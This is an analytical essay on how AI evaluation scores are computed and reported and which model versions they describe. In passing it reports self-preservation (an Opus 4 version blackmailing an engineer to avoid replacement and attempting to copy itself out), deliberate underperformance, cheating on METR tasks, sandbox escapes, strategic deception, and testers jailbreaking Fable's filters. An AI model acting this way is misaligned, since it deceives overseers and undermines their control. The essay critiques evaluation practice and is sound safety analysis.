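The lab-protocol test from earlier had 100 questions, and the model got about 62 right. Another developer who wrote 100 equally good questions would probably get a somewhat different score from the same model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) accounts for this by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the developer might have asked. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For 62 out of 100, the standard error is 4.9 points and a 95% confidence interval is roughly 52 to 72.

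A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Repeating the run reduces the uncertainty from this inconsistency, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Scores on the lab-protocol test had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, so inconsistency accounts for 9 of the total variance of about 24. Averaging five runs cuts the 9 to 1.8, which lowers the standard error from 4.9 points to 4.0. A million runs would lower it only to 3.8. If the developer had instead used the same 500 attempts on 500 different questions, the standard error would have been about 2.2.

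Miller works through a similar case in which question difficulty is evenly spread. Two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third and six reduce it by five-ninths, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. He also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour the developer is trying to measure. Lowering it may also fail to make scores steady. Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time, but their agents' scores still varied from run to run. Across all their settings, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

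These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get a whole group wrong. The correction adds a term to the variance for how much the scores within each group vary together. When Miller added this term for an Anthropic model's DROP results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A weapons test with ten questions about each of ten protocols would presumably have the same problem on a smaller scale.

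Whether the choice of questions matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. For a claim about benchmark accuracy, more runs are enough to reduce the uncertainty, and five runs of the lab-protocol test leave a standard error of 1.3 points. For generalized accuracy, the standard error after five runs is 4.0 points. Safety claims are nearly always about generalized accuracy, because they concern how the model performs beyond the 100 questions in the test.

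A developer can find out whether it needs more runs or more questions by separating the variance between runs from the variance between questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the research behind NIST's overview, does this for a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are valid. The models were fairly consistent on each table question but did much better on some questions than on others, so extra questions would help more than extra runs. They were less consistent on each argument question, so extra runs would be more useful there than for the tables.

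If a developer tunes its prompts on some of a test's questions during elicitation, it should report the score only on the rest, which makes a small test even smaller. NAAIMES calls failing to hold out questions this way one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning. On a 100-question test, that leaves about 25 for the final score, with a standard error of nearly 10 points on a single run.

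Many safety tests also end with a score of 0%, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. If a model fails all 100 independent questions, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 attempts (k = 30), a 3% chance per attempt becomes a 60% chance of at least one success.

Comparing two checkpoints is easier than measuring either one if both answer the same questions. The developer can take the difference on each question, which removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Even with this method, Miller estimates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. Few tests of dangerous abilities are that large, which is one reason McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report the uncertainty and number of runs with each score.

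### The best score in every domain

Suppose checkpoint A scores 70 on a biology test and 40 on a hacking test, while checkpoint B scores 45 and 68. A developer that reports the highest score in each domain will publish 70 and 68. Neither checkpoint had both scores, and perhaps no checkpoint could have if the training that improved one skill damaged the other.

The composite is still useful as an upper bound. If both thresholds are 75 and the composite's scores are 70 and 68, the developer can conclude that neither checkpoint reached either threshold in testing. Anthropic likewise reports its highest scores as an estimate of the ceiling. The bound applies only to the checkpoints the developer tested, with the harness it used.

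The same reasoning applies across variants. If a helpful-only variant solves 60% of the tasks and the safety-trained one solves 10%, 60% is the upper bound. Averaging the two would give 35%, which is too low for the attacker and too high for the ordinary user.

A composite score is much less useful once it crosses a threshold, especially when the danger requires two skills at once. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. Every model Anthropic tested could produce designs that did one or the other, but none could reliably do both. If Anthropic had scored assembly and evasion separately and kept the best result for each, it would have wrongly concluded that the models could reliably do both.

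Composites can also make progress look faster than it is. If a developer tests three checkpoints of one model and ten of the next, the second model's composite will tend to be higher even if the models are equally capable.

### When the model cheats

Before combining any attempts, the developer has to decide which ones count. For example, a model might make 100 attempts, of which 60 are honest successes, 20 are honest failures and 20 reach the right answer by cheating. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 75% if the developer excludes the cheating attempts.

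Such a choice affected METR's (2026) assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, far more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

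| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and the two larger estimates lie outside the 95% interval around 11.3 hours. An interval calculated under one rule accounts for chance variation in the tasks and attempts, but not for the possibility that the rule is wrong.

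None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success overrates one that couldn't. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

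METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. But it concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion seems reasonable, but if a company had published only "11.3 hours", readers would not have known how much that figure depended on the rule.

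Exclusions don't always involve cheating. The leaderboard that left out nine of Claude Fable 5.2's tasks did so because a fallback model had helped with them. Anthropic applied the same kind of rule when it chose between marking suspect BrowseComp answers wrong and rerunning them.

### Several tests, one decision

A developer could also combine its tests mechanically at the last step, such as by flagging a model if any test crosses its threshold. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag a harmless model about 40% of the time. The developer could instead require all ten tests to cross their thresholds. But if each test has a 90% chance of detecting a dangerous model, all ten will detect it only about 35% of the time. Tests of one model are seldom independent, so the real figures would be less extreme, but either rule can still produce many errors.

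Anthropic avoids some of this by giving its tests different roles. A low score on a "rule-out" test is enough to show that a model lacks an ability, while a high score means only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. "Rule-in" tests are harder and require consistent success, but they aren't decisive either, because the chief executive and another senior official make the final decision based on all the evidence.

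Automated biology tests could mostly no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the higher of two danger levels. It was the first Anthropic model to pass all six rule-out thresholds on one set of six tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on expert testers and trials with human participants. In one trial, scientists with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign, but later lowered this threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. The result was reassuring under both thresholds, but an average of 3 would have been a warning only under the original one.

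The trial is also hard to compare with earlier ones. Participants who used the previous model, Opus 4.5, made fewer critical errors (5.6), but they also had four days for the task instead of three, so the newer model was not necessarily less helpful. The card gives no formula for weighting such a result, so someone has to judge how much it counts.

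## Do the results describe the model that was released?

A published score can come from a different model from the one people use, even if the developer averaged its runs correctly and reported the error. Developers sometimes test a different version on purpose, such as one without refusal training when they measure weapons-related capabilities. They may also have to test an earlier version because a test that takes weeks has to start before training ends.

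| How the tested version differs | Likely effect on the score | What the score is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Usually lower for ability, unpredictable for behaviour | What the model could do, or tended to do, at that stage |
| Helpful-only variant | Higher for dangerous abilities | What an attacker could do after getting past refusals |
| Filters off | Higher on topics the filters block | What trusted customers, or someone who stole the weights, could do |
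| Filters on | Lower on those topics | How well the protections hold against the attacks tried |
| More reasoning effort | Usually higher for ability | The model's ceiling, not its everyday performance |
| Update after the test | Either way | The model before the update |

A difference between the tested model and the released one does little harm when it makes the developer's claim harder to support. For example, if a helpful-only variant fails a test of weapons capability at the highest effort setting, the safeguarded product would very probably fail too. But the released model might still pass a test that an early checkpoint failed.

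Reasoning effort also affects safety scores. Anthropic sent Claude Opus 4 tens of thousands of prompts, including plainly harmful requests. The model responded harmlessly to 97.92% of the harmful requests in its standard mode and 98.94% in its extended thinking mode, where it reasons for longer. The rate of harmful responses was therefore about half as high with extended thinking (1.1% versus 2.1%). The overall figure of 98.43% is the midpoint of the two harmless response rates, not the rate for either mode.

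Testers can lower a model's score by limiting how much text it may produce. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress on its shorter hacking tests, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this limit understates what the models can do. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth.

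### Apollo's test of an early Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for faults in Opus 4 that Anthropic's own assessment might miss, and gave Apollo an early snapshot of the model. Apollo tested whether the snapshot would deceive people or sabotage their work to reach a goal. Most of the scenarios told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used the ordinary instruction to be a helpful, honest assistant.

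The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes continued the deception when questioned afterwards. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also deliberately underperform when it encountered information that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised against deploying it, either to the public or inside Anthropic.

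Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt, the text a business gives a model before users start talking to it. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the dataset, made several other rounds of changes and reported that the final model was about as cautious as its predecessors.

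The evidence for this improvement came from Anthropic's own tests. An automated tool put the final model through scenarios similar to Apollo's, and the model behaved roughly like other released models. Early snapshots had stated goals ranging from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation, while the final model usually stated harmless ones. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's own tests on the final model.

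This is decent evidence that the released model was different, partly because Anthropic could identify a cause. It doesn't show how much of the deception remained, and some related faults clearly did. In one test, the final Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when told that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only alternative was to accept being replaced. The final model also usually continued an attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already begun one, because Anthropic had added training against this only very late.

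Apollo tested an early snapshot, so its advice can't be applied directly to the model Anthropic released, but we also can't say that the released model passed Apollo's tests. The obvious remedy was to run the same scenarios on the released model. This would have been necessary even if the early results had been reassuring, because later training can introduce faults as well as remove them.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

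AISI tested two checkpoints that were both publicly called Claude Mythos Preview. One of AISI's hardest exercises, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that a model must carry out without help. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 steps. The post gave the model's name and announcement date but didn't specify a checkpoint.

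In May, AISI said that Anthropic had since given it a newer checkpoint, which finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what leading models can do.

The success rate doubled, but each checkpoint had only ten attempts. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large. Together, the checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, those successes would fall among the attempts at random. Of the 184,756 ways to divide 20 attempts into two groups of ten, 34,166 (18.5%) put three or fewer successes in the first group. A gap at least this large in the other direction is just as likely. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.37, so these counts alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better.

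The results don't show that the two checkpoints are equal either. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need nearly 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with this test. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, which helps explain why there were only ten.

A second exercise, a simulated industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", adds some evidence. The earlier checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, an exact test on both exercises together gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is lower than 0.37 but still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

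The best reason to believe that the newer checkpoint is stronger comes from other tests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It separated an "early" internal checkpoint from the "April" version that Anthropic gave to its partners. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend. The April version was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI's exercises contributed to that jump, so the index isn't a fully independent check, but other tests contributed too.

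Mixing up the checkpoints had already confused a public argument about whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Some people said it wasn't, and Epoch AI concluded that they weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the scores they cited came from the early checkpoint. AISI's figures could have misled readers in the same way, because GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview checkpoint each finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

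### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) have identical weights, as do their 5.2 successors. Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners. Everyone else gets Fable 5, which has extra filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities or build competing models. When a filter is triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead.

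On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 programming tasks, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Opus took over partway through 20.9% of Fable's trials. If those trials had gone as well as an average Opus trial, and the others as well as an average Mythos trial, Fable would have scored 86.9%. Its actual score was 2.6 points lower, so a reader can't reliably work out Fable's score from the scores of the two models it combines. The filters may have reacted to tasks on which Opus is weak, or changing models partway through may lower performance. Chance may also explain part of the gap.

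The same product can also behave differently for different customers. A programmer using Fable through Anthropic's API gets no fallback by default, so a blocked request fails. If the 20.9% of trials had all failed, Fable could have scored at most 79.1%. The same weights could therefore have scored 88.0%, 84.3% or below 80%, depending on the system they ran in.

The gap is far wider in cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 turned known browser crashes into working attacks in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Anthropic published no such scores for Fable. It said the filters reacted consistently in every cyber test, so Fable performs almost identically to Opus. The 88.4% score is the right one for judging what a trusted partner or someone who stole the weights could do, but it tells readers very little about what an ordinary customer could do with Fable.

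Anthropic's argument about Fable is plausible but would benefit from a direct measurement. On another test of writing attacks, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, and the stronger model did the work until then. A score for Fable itself would show whether Opus gains much from continuing the stronger model's work.

Other parts of the same system card describe other versions. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for the expert probing, the trials of weapons planning and the automated tests about known biological weapons, but ran the automated tests about novel weapons on the final Mythos 5. In a footnote, Anthropic says it never directly compared the two versions but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The Mythos Preview case is a reason to check such expectations, and running even one test on both versions would have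 given readers some evidence of whether they were similar.

The main behavioural audit tested Mythos 5 without its product safeguards in about 2,900 simulated investigations. Anthropic ran about 440 more on Fable with its filters on. Fable seemed harder to misuse than other recent Claude models, but Opus 4.8 had supplied responses in more than half of the conversations, so the result partly measures Opus 4.8.

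To assign a score to the right version, a reader needs to know:

- which checkpoint the developer tested, and whether it is the released one;
- whether it had refusal training, and which filters were on;
- what happened when a filter blocked a request, and how often;
- the effort setting and any limit on tokens.

The first item resembles what the STREAM standard requests about model versions. Anthropic reported much of this information for Fable and Mythos. As with Opus 4.6, the scores come from the final snapshot unless the text says otherwise, and Anthropic usually names the product. However, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected mislabeled figures in three sections, changing "Mythos" to "Fable".

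On the same day, Anthropic's changelog recorded a change to the product itself. One of Fable's original safeguards had altered the model's abilities while it was running, to hinder work on rival models. Anthropic replaced this safeguard with the fallback to Opus. A customer who tested Fable on such work before and after the change could have got different results from the same weights. If Anthropic keeps to its rule of falling back to the newest Opus, each new Opus will also alter the answers to blocked requests, without any change to Fable.

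### When the version without safeguards scores lower

Opus 4's rate of harmless responses on a safety test rose from 98.43% to 98.76% when Anthropic added its strongest filters. The change is about the size of the stated margins of error, but it was not all due to chance, because the filters blocked every harmful response about biology when Anthropic reran those prompts.

On a test of ability, the version without safeguards should do at least as well as the version with them. Anthropic's summary of results fits this pattern on the four tests where it gives scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two tie at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, and Mythos leads by 0.3, 0.5 and 3.7 points on the others. The leads of 0.3 and 0.5 points are so small that they could easily reverse if Anthropic ran the tests again, and a reversal of that size would not be evidence against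 the pattern.

A large reversal would be a warning about the test. If a helpful-only variant scores 50% on a weapons test and the safeguarded version scores 60%, then the underlying ability is probably nearer 60%, and the developer has failed to bring it out. The variant may come from an earlier checkpoint, or removing the refusals may have damaged its skills. It may also have kept some of its reluctance. (Fable would need more care, because some of its points belong to Opus.)

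Anthropic found signs of that reluctance in the helpful-only Mythos 5. It searched 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance, and researchers reviewed the nine most suspicious. In six, the model's reasoning included refusing as an option but settled on doing the task properly. In two more, the task was to design DNA fragments that would evade safety screening, and the model's reasoning included a plan to limit its effort. Anthropic doubted that this had much effect, since the designs seemed no worse than usual and several of its most important tests involved nothing harmful.

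That seems reasonable for eight transcripts out of 2,440, although the search relied on another Claude model to find the suspicious ones. A helpful-only score can also be low for more ordinary reasons. On one long virology task, the helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the older Opus 4.7's 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps that earn points, and it kept the stronger protections in place.

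### What outside testers received

AISI tested the hacking ability of early Mythos 5 checkpoints. These checkpoints matched Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", completing it in 6 of 10 attempts, but never completed "Cooling Tower", which Mythos Preview had completed three times. Given the experience with Mythos Preview, a reader can't assume that the released Mythos 5 would also have failed. AISI drew no strong conclusion about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

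AISI did test the final version of Fable's cyber safeguards, but in what it called a "compressed testing window". Within a few hours, its testers found a way to get answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. They were still testing when Anthropic released Fable. AISI warned that the time its testers took doesn't show how robust Fable is compared with other models, because they were adapting their methods as they went.

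METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The snapshot generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but that checkpoint may have been weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

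SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, asks developers for access to two versions of a model. One should be as close as possible to the product, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and the other should have no safety training or filters. Its policy is to disclose which configurations it received and how long it had access to them, and to state in its public report when it thinks the access was inadequate.

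## What do developers disclose today?

SecureBio has promised to name the versions it received, but only for its own tests. For most published results, readers depend on what the developer chose to report. Anthropic describes its checkpoints at some length, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more detail on safeguards and repeated attacks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints tested | "Multiple" for Claude Opus 4.6, with no count | No count in the description of Astra's safety tests |
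| Variants tested | Safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots, plus the final candidate | Astra with or without system-level safeguards, depending on the test |
| Is each score tied to a checkpoint? | Final snapshot by default, but many dangerous-capability scores come from the highest-scoring one | Older models in comparisons may be later versions than those tested at launch |
| Runs per test | For Opus 4.6, five by default on ordinary benchmarks and "multiple" on agentic risk tests | No general number for the safety tests |
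| Aggregation rule | The mean on some tests, the highest-scoring snapshot on many risk tests | The average for prompt injection, the worst case over n attempts for multi-turn jailbreaks |
| Uncertainty | Margins of error on some safety tests | 95% intervals on a fixed set of jailbreaks |
| Corrections | Dated changelog, often with old and new values | Dated changelog, without the old values for the one corrected score |

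System-level safeguards are filters and other protections that OpenAI puts around a model, as opposed to behaviour the model learned in training. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

### At least five snapshots of Opus 4.6

Anthropic says it tested three groups of models for Opus 4.6: "multiple" snapshots with safety training, "multiple" helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. If "multiple" means at least two, and no model belongs to more than one group, Anthropic tested at least five models. It doesn't give the actual number, which could be much higher. In the next section of the card, it refers to production release candidates in the plural, so there may have been more than one.

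The card reports results for the final snapshot by default, but for many of the dangerous-capability tests it reports the score of "whichever snapshot scored highest". If one of those scores has no label, a reader can't tell whether it belongs to the released model or to another snapshot.

The highest score on a test probably comes from a snapshot other than the final one. If Anthropic tested five equally good snapshots, the final one would score highest on about one test in five, so about four-fifths of the highest scores would come from models that were never released. With ten snapshots, the share would be nine-tenths. The snapshots weren't equally good, though. The final one had the most training, which may have raised its scores, while the helpful-only ones didn't refuse dangerous tasks.

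The highest score among the snapshots is still an upper bound on the released model's score if that model took the same test. But Anthropic doesn't say in this passage that every snapshot took every test, and the reader can't tell how far below the maximum the released model scored.

A card that gives one score per test also leaves out the trend during training. Anthropic says it based its decision about Opus 4.6 partly on such trends. Suppose successive snapshots scored 30, 40 and 50 on one test, and 50, 50 and 50 on another. The highest score is 50 on both, but only the first test's scores suggest that more training would raise the result. Readers who see only the 50 can't check Anthropic's view of the trend.

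### How Anthropic's wording has changed

Anthropic was already testing many snapshots of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it says that different snapshots were strong in different domains, as with "previous Claude 4 models". So Anthropic counted every snapshot's scores in response to a pattern it had seen before.

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that results come from the final snapshot "and include safeguards" unless it says otherwise. Its default for Opus 4.6 covered only the snapshot, so readers had to work out separately which safeguards were on.

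The word "safeguards" is still ambiguous. In the same paragraph, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, which suggests the word refers at least partly to refusal training. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic uses the word for the measures that block certain cybersecurity requests. An unlabelled score could therefore come from the complete product or from the safety-trained model without its filters.

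Anthropic also shortened its general account of how it uses snapshots. The Opus 5 version still mentions "multiple model snapshots", and says that the final decision depends on the release candidate and the trends leading up to it. But it no longer lists the three groups, explains that scores from any snapshot enter the assessment, or includes the sentence about reporting the highest-scoring snapshot. This account alone doesn't show whether Anthropic changed its method or only its description.

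Anthropic's description of the helpful-only variant has also changed. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed safeguards and other harmlessness training. For Opus 5, it described a version without any safeguards. The executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". This may only be loose wording, but a variant that keeps some safety training could, like the helpful-only Mythos 5, also keep some reluctance, making its score a less reliable ceiling.

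The Opus 5.5 summary is clearer about one important group of tests. Anthropic tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards that it applies in production, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Because the summary says that these safeguards were absent, readers know that the result describes the model on its own and that customers may see more requests blocked.

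By November 2026, readers also had to track more than one fallback model. According to Help Net Security, when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology. A test of Fable 5.2 that includes both kinds of request can therefore contain answers from three models. The original Fable 5 fell back to what was then Anthropic's newest Opus. Fable 5.2 does not, although Opus 5.5 had already been out for more than a month.

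The name of the tested version can also get lost when a developer reports somebody else's test. According to Mowshowitz, METR, one of the outside testers of Mythos 5.2, received a stronger early version that it knew as "Model 3 Early". In the passages he reproduces from the card, METR's findings refer to "[Claude Mythos 5.2]", and the square brackets presumably mark where this name replaced METR's own label. Someone who read only those passages would think METR had tested the released model.

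This difference strengthens METR's main conclusion. METR thought it unlikely that the model it tested could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, and the released model is weaker at such research, so it should be even less likely to do so. If METR had tested a model weaker than the released one, testing it in place of the released model would have hidden a serious gap in the evidence.

### Ordinary benchmarks get more detail

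Anthropic reports the number of trials much more precisely when it tests Opus 4.6 on ordinary benchmarks. It runs five trials by default, but it ran SWE-bench 25 times and each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks 15 times (1,335 attempts).

A reader can use these numbers to put an upper limit on a score's standard error from run-to-run variation. This error is largest when a model has a 50% chance of solving each task. In that case, one pass through Terminal-Bench would have a standard error of 5.3 points, and 15 attempts per task would reduce it to 1.4 points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 25 runs would reduce it from 2.2 points to about 0.4. The real figures should be lower, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

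For the agentic tests of catastrophic risk, Anthropic says only that it sampled each snapshot "multiple times". The standard error from run-to-run variation would be about three times as large with two samples as with twenty. A reader therefore knows more about the precision of a programming score than about that of a score used to help judge whether the model is dangerous.

The need for secrecy justifies only part of this difference. Publishing the questions in a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, but reporting that the model attempted each question ten times could not. A developer might reasonably object that a dated list of snapshots would reveal to competitors something about how it trains its models. That is a reason to leave out the dates and perhaps the stage of training, but it is a weak reason to leave out the number of snapshots and no reason to leave out the number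 of attempts.

Some more recent results on dangerous abilities do include counts. Anthropic had people work with Mythos 5.2 on scientific scenarios, one of which involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports that 13 of the 16 participants in that scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. This is the participants' opinion, and Anthropic doesn't mention in that passage any comparison with a group that worked without the model. But because Anthropic gave the count rather than just "81% of participants", readers can see how few people took part and calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54 to 96%.

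The number of test cases is useful in the same way. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be completed only by escaping the sandbox. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the scenarios are independent, the difference between two rates near 3% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The 0.2-point difference is therefore very weak evidence that Mythos 5.2 does better than Opus 5.5, but the improvement on Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance.

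Other results have no numbers. The METR passages on Mythos 5.2 report that it solves "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks, each equivalent to about a month of academic work. That could mean 55% or 90%. Earlier models solved between about half and three quarters of another long task, which the new model "nearly saturates". Nobody could use these descriptions to check whether a later model had improved.

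### The versions in OpenAI's comparisons

OpenAI explains that the Astra card's comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have one score in its own card and a different one in Astra's, and both could be correct.

Which version of the older model to use in a comparison depends on the question. Suppose an older model scored 80 at launch and 85 after an update, and the new model scores 90. A customer choosing between them today should compare 85 with 90, while someone measuring progress between releases should compare 80 with 90. Taking the older model's score from the new card would show only 5 points of progress instead of 10. OpenAI also warns against using scores from earlier cards in such comparisons, because its policies, graders and data change over time.

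The choice of questions can favour the new model too. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases where its existing models were giving less than ideal answers. If an old and a new model each failed 10% of requests, and their failures were unrelated, the old model would score close to 0% on a test made up only of its own consistent failures, while the new one would score about 90%. Models from the same company share many weaknesses, so the real distortion should be smaller, but a new model's lead on such a test still partly results from how OpenAI chose the questions.

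OpenAI discloses a similar problem with its fixed set of jailbreaks. Other AI models wrote the prompts, with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to refuse less often than Astra. For half of the prompts in each test, OpenAI used an attacker model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This helps show whether Astra learned to resist more than the attacks in its training, but it doesn't make the comparison with the older models fair.

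For many of its safety tests, OpenAI states which protections were on. It ran the difficult conversations and jailbreaks on the model without system-level safeguards, and ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group on. For conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tested an added safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Anthropic says it includes safeguards by default when testing Opus 5, so readers need to know which protections were on in each test before comparing the two companies' safety scores.

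The Astra card also clearly states how OpenAI combined results from repeated attacks. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, an attacker can adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. For prompt injection, where malicious instructions in a web page or document try to redirect the model, OpenAI instead reports the average success rate per query. That rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra.

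The same model can look very different under the two rules. If prompt injection attempts were independent, a model that resists 96.23% of them would have only about a 2% chance of resisting 100 in a row. At 99.79%, the chance would be about 81%. A developer could accurately report that the newer model is 99.79% robust, or that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about one time in five.

OpenAI has sometimes used one version's results as evidence about another. In its card for GPT-5.5, it generally treated that model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra computation in parallel. It tested Pro separately in certain cases where the extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This is a sensible way to save effort if OpenAI correctly judges where the difference matters. Because OpenAI disclosed the practice, readers can tell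 that many of Pro's safety results are inferences, which the scores alone wouldn't show.

### Evidence spread over several documents

A single system card may not contain all the evidence a developer has published. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, is about fifteen times as long as the model card, so someone who reads only the model card sees a small part of what Google published. Anyone who combines a score from one document with a safety claim from the other also has to confirm that both describe the same version and settings.

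Anthropic instead publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report covering all its models at the time. Each system card explains how the new model changes the latest overall assessment. In the Opus 5 card, for example, Anthropic rates the risk of harmful behaviour by the model itself as very low, partly because it had already rated Claude Fable 5 that way and Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Readers who want to check the earlier rating have to go back to the earlier documents.

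Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that it could let Anthropic rely on an old argument for too long, since each new model differs only a little from the last. His worry is reasonable, because if Anthropic dismisses five small increases in capability one at a time, it may never consider whether they are important in total. The regular Risk Reports should help if Anthropic uses them to reassess the original argument.

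Anthropic also says it may omit expensive work, such as trials with human participants, for a model that doesn't advance the frontier. And if a model has crossed a threshold but already has the required protections, Anthropic may discuss the threshold in less detail. This makes sense for the release decision, because a more exact answer wouldn't change the protections. But it leaves gaps in the record for anyone tracking a dangerous ability from one model to the next.

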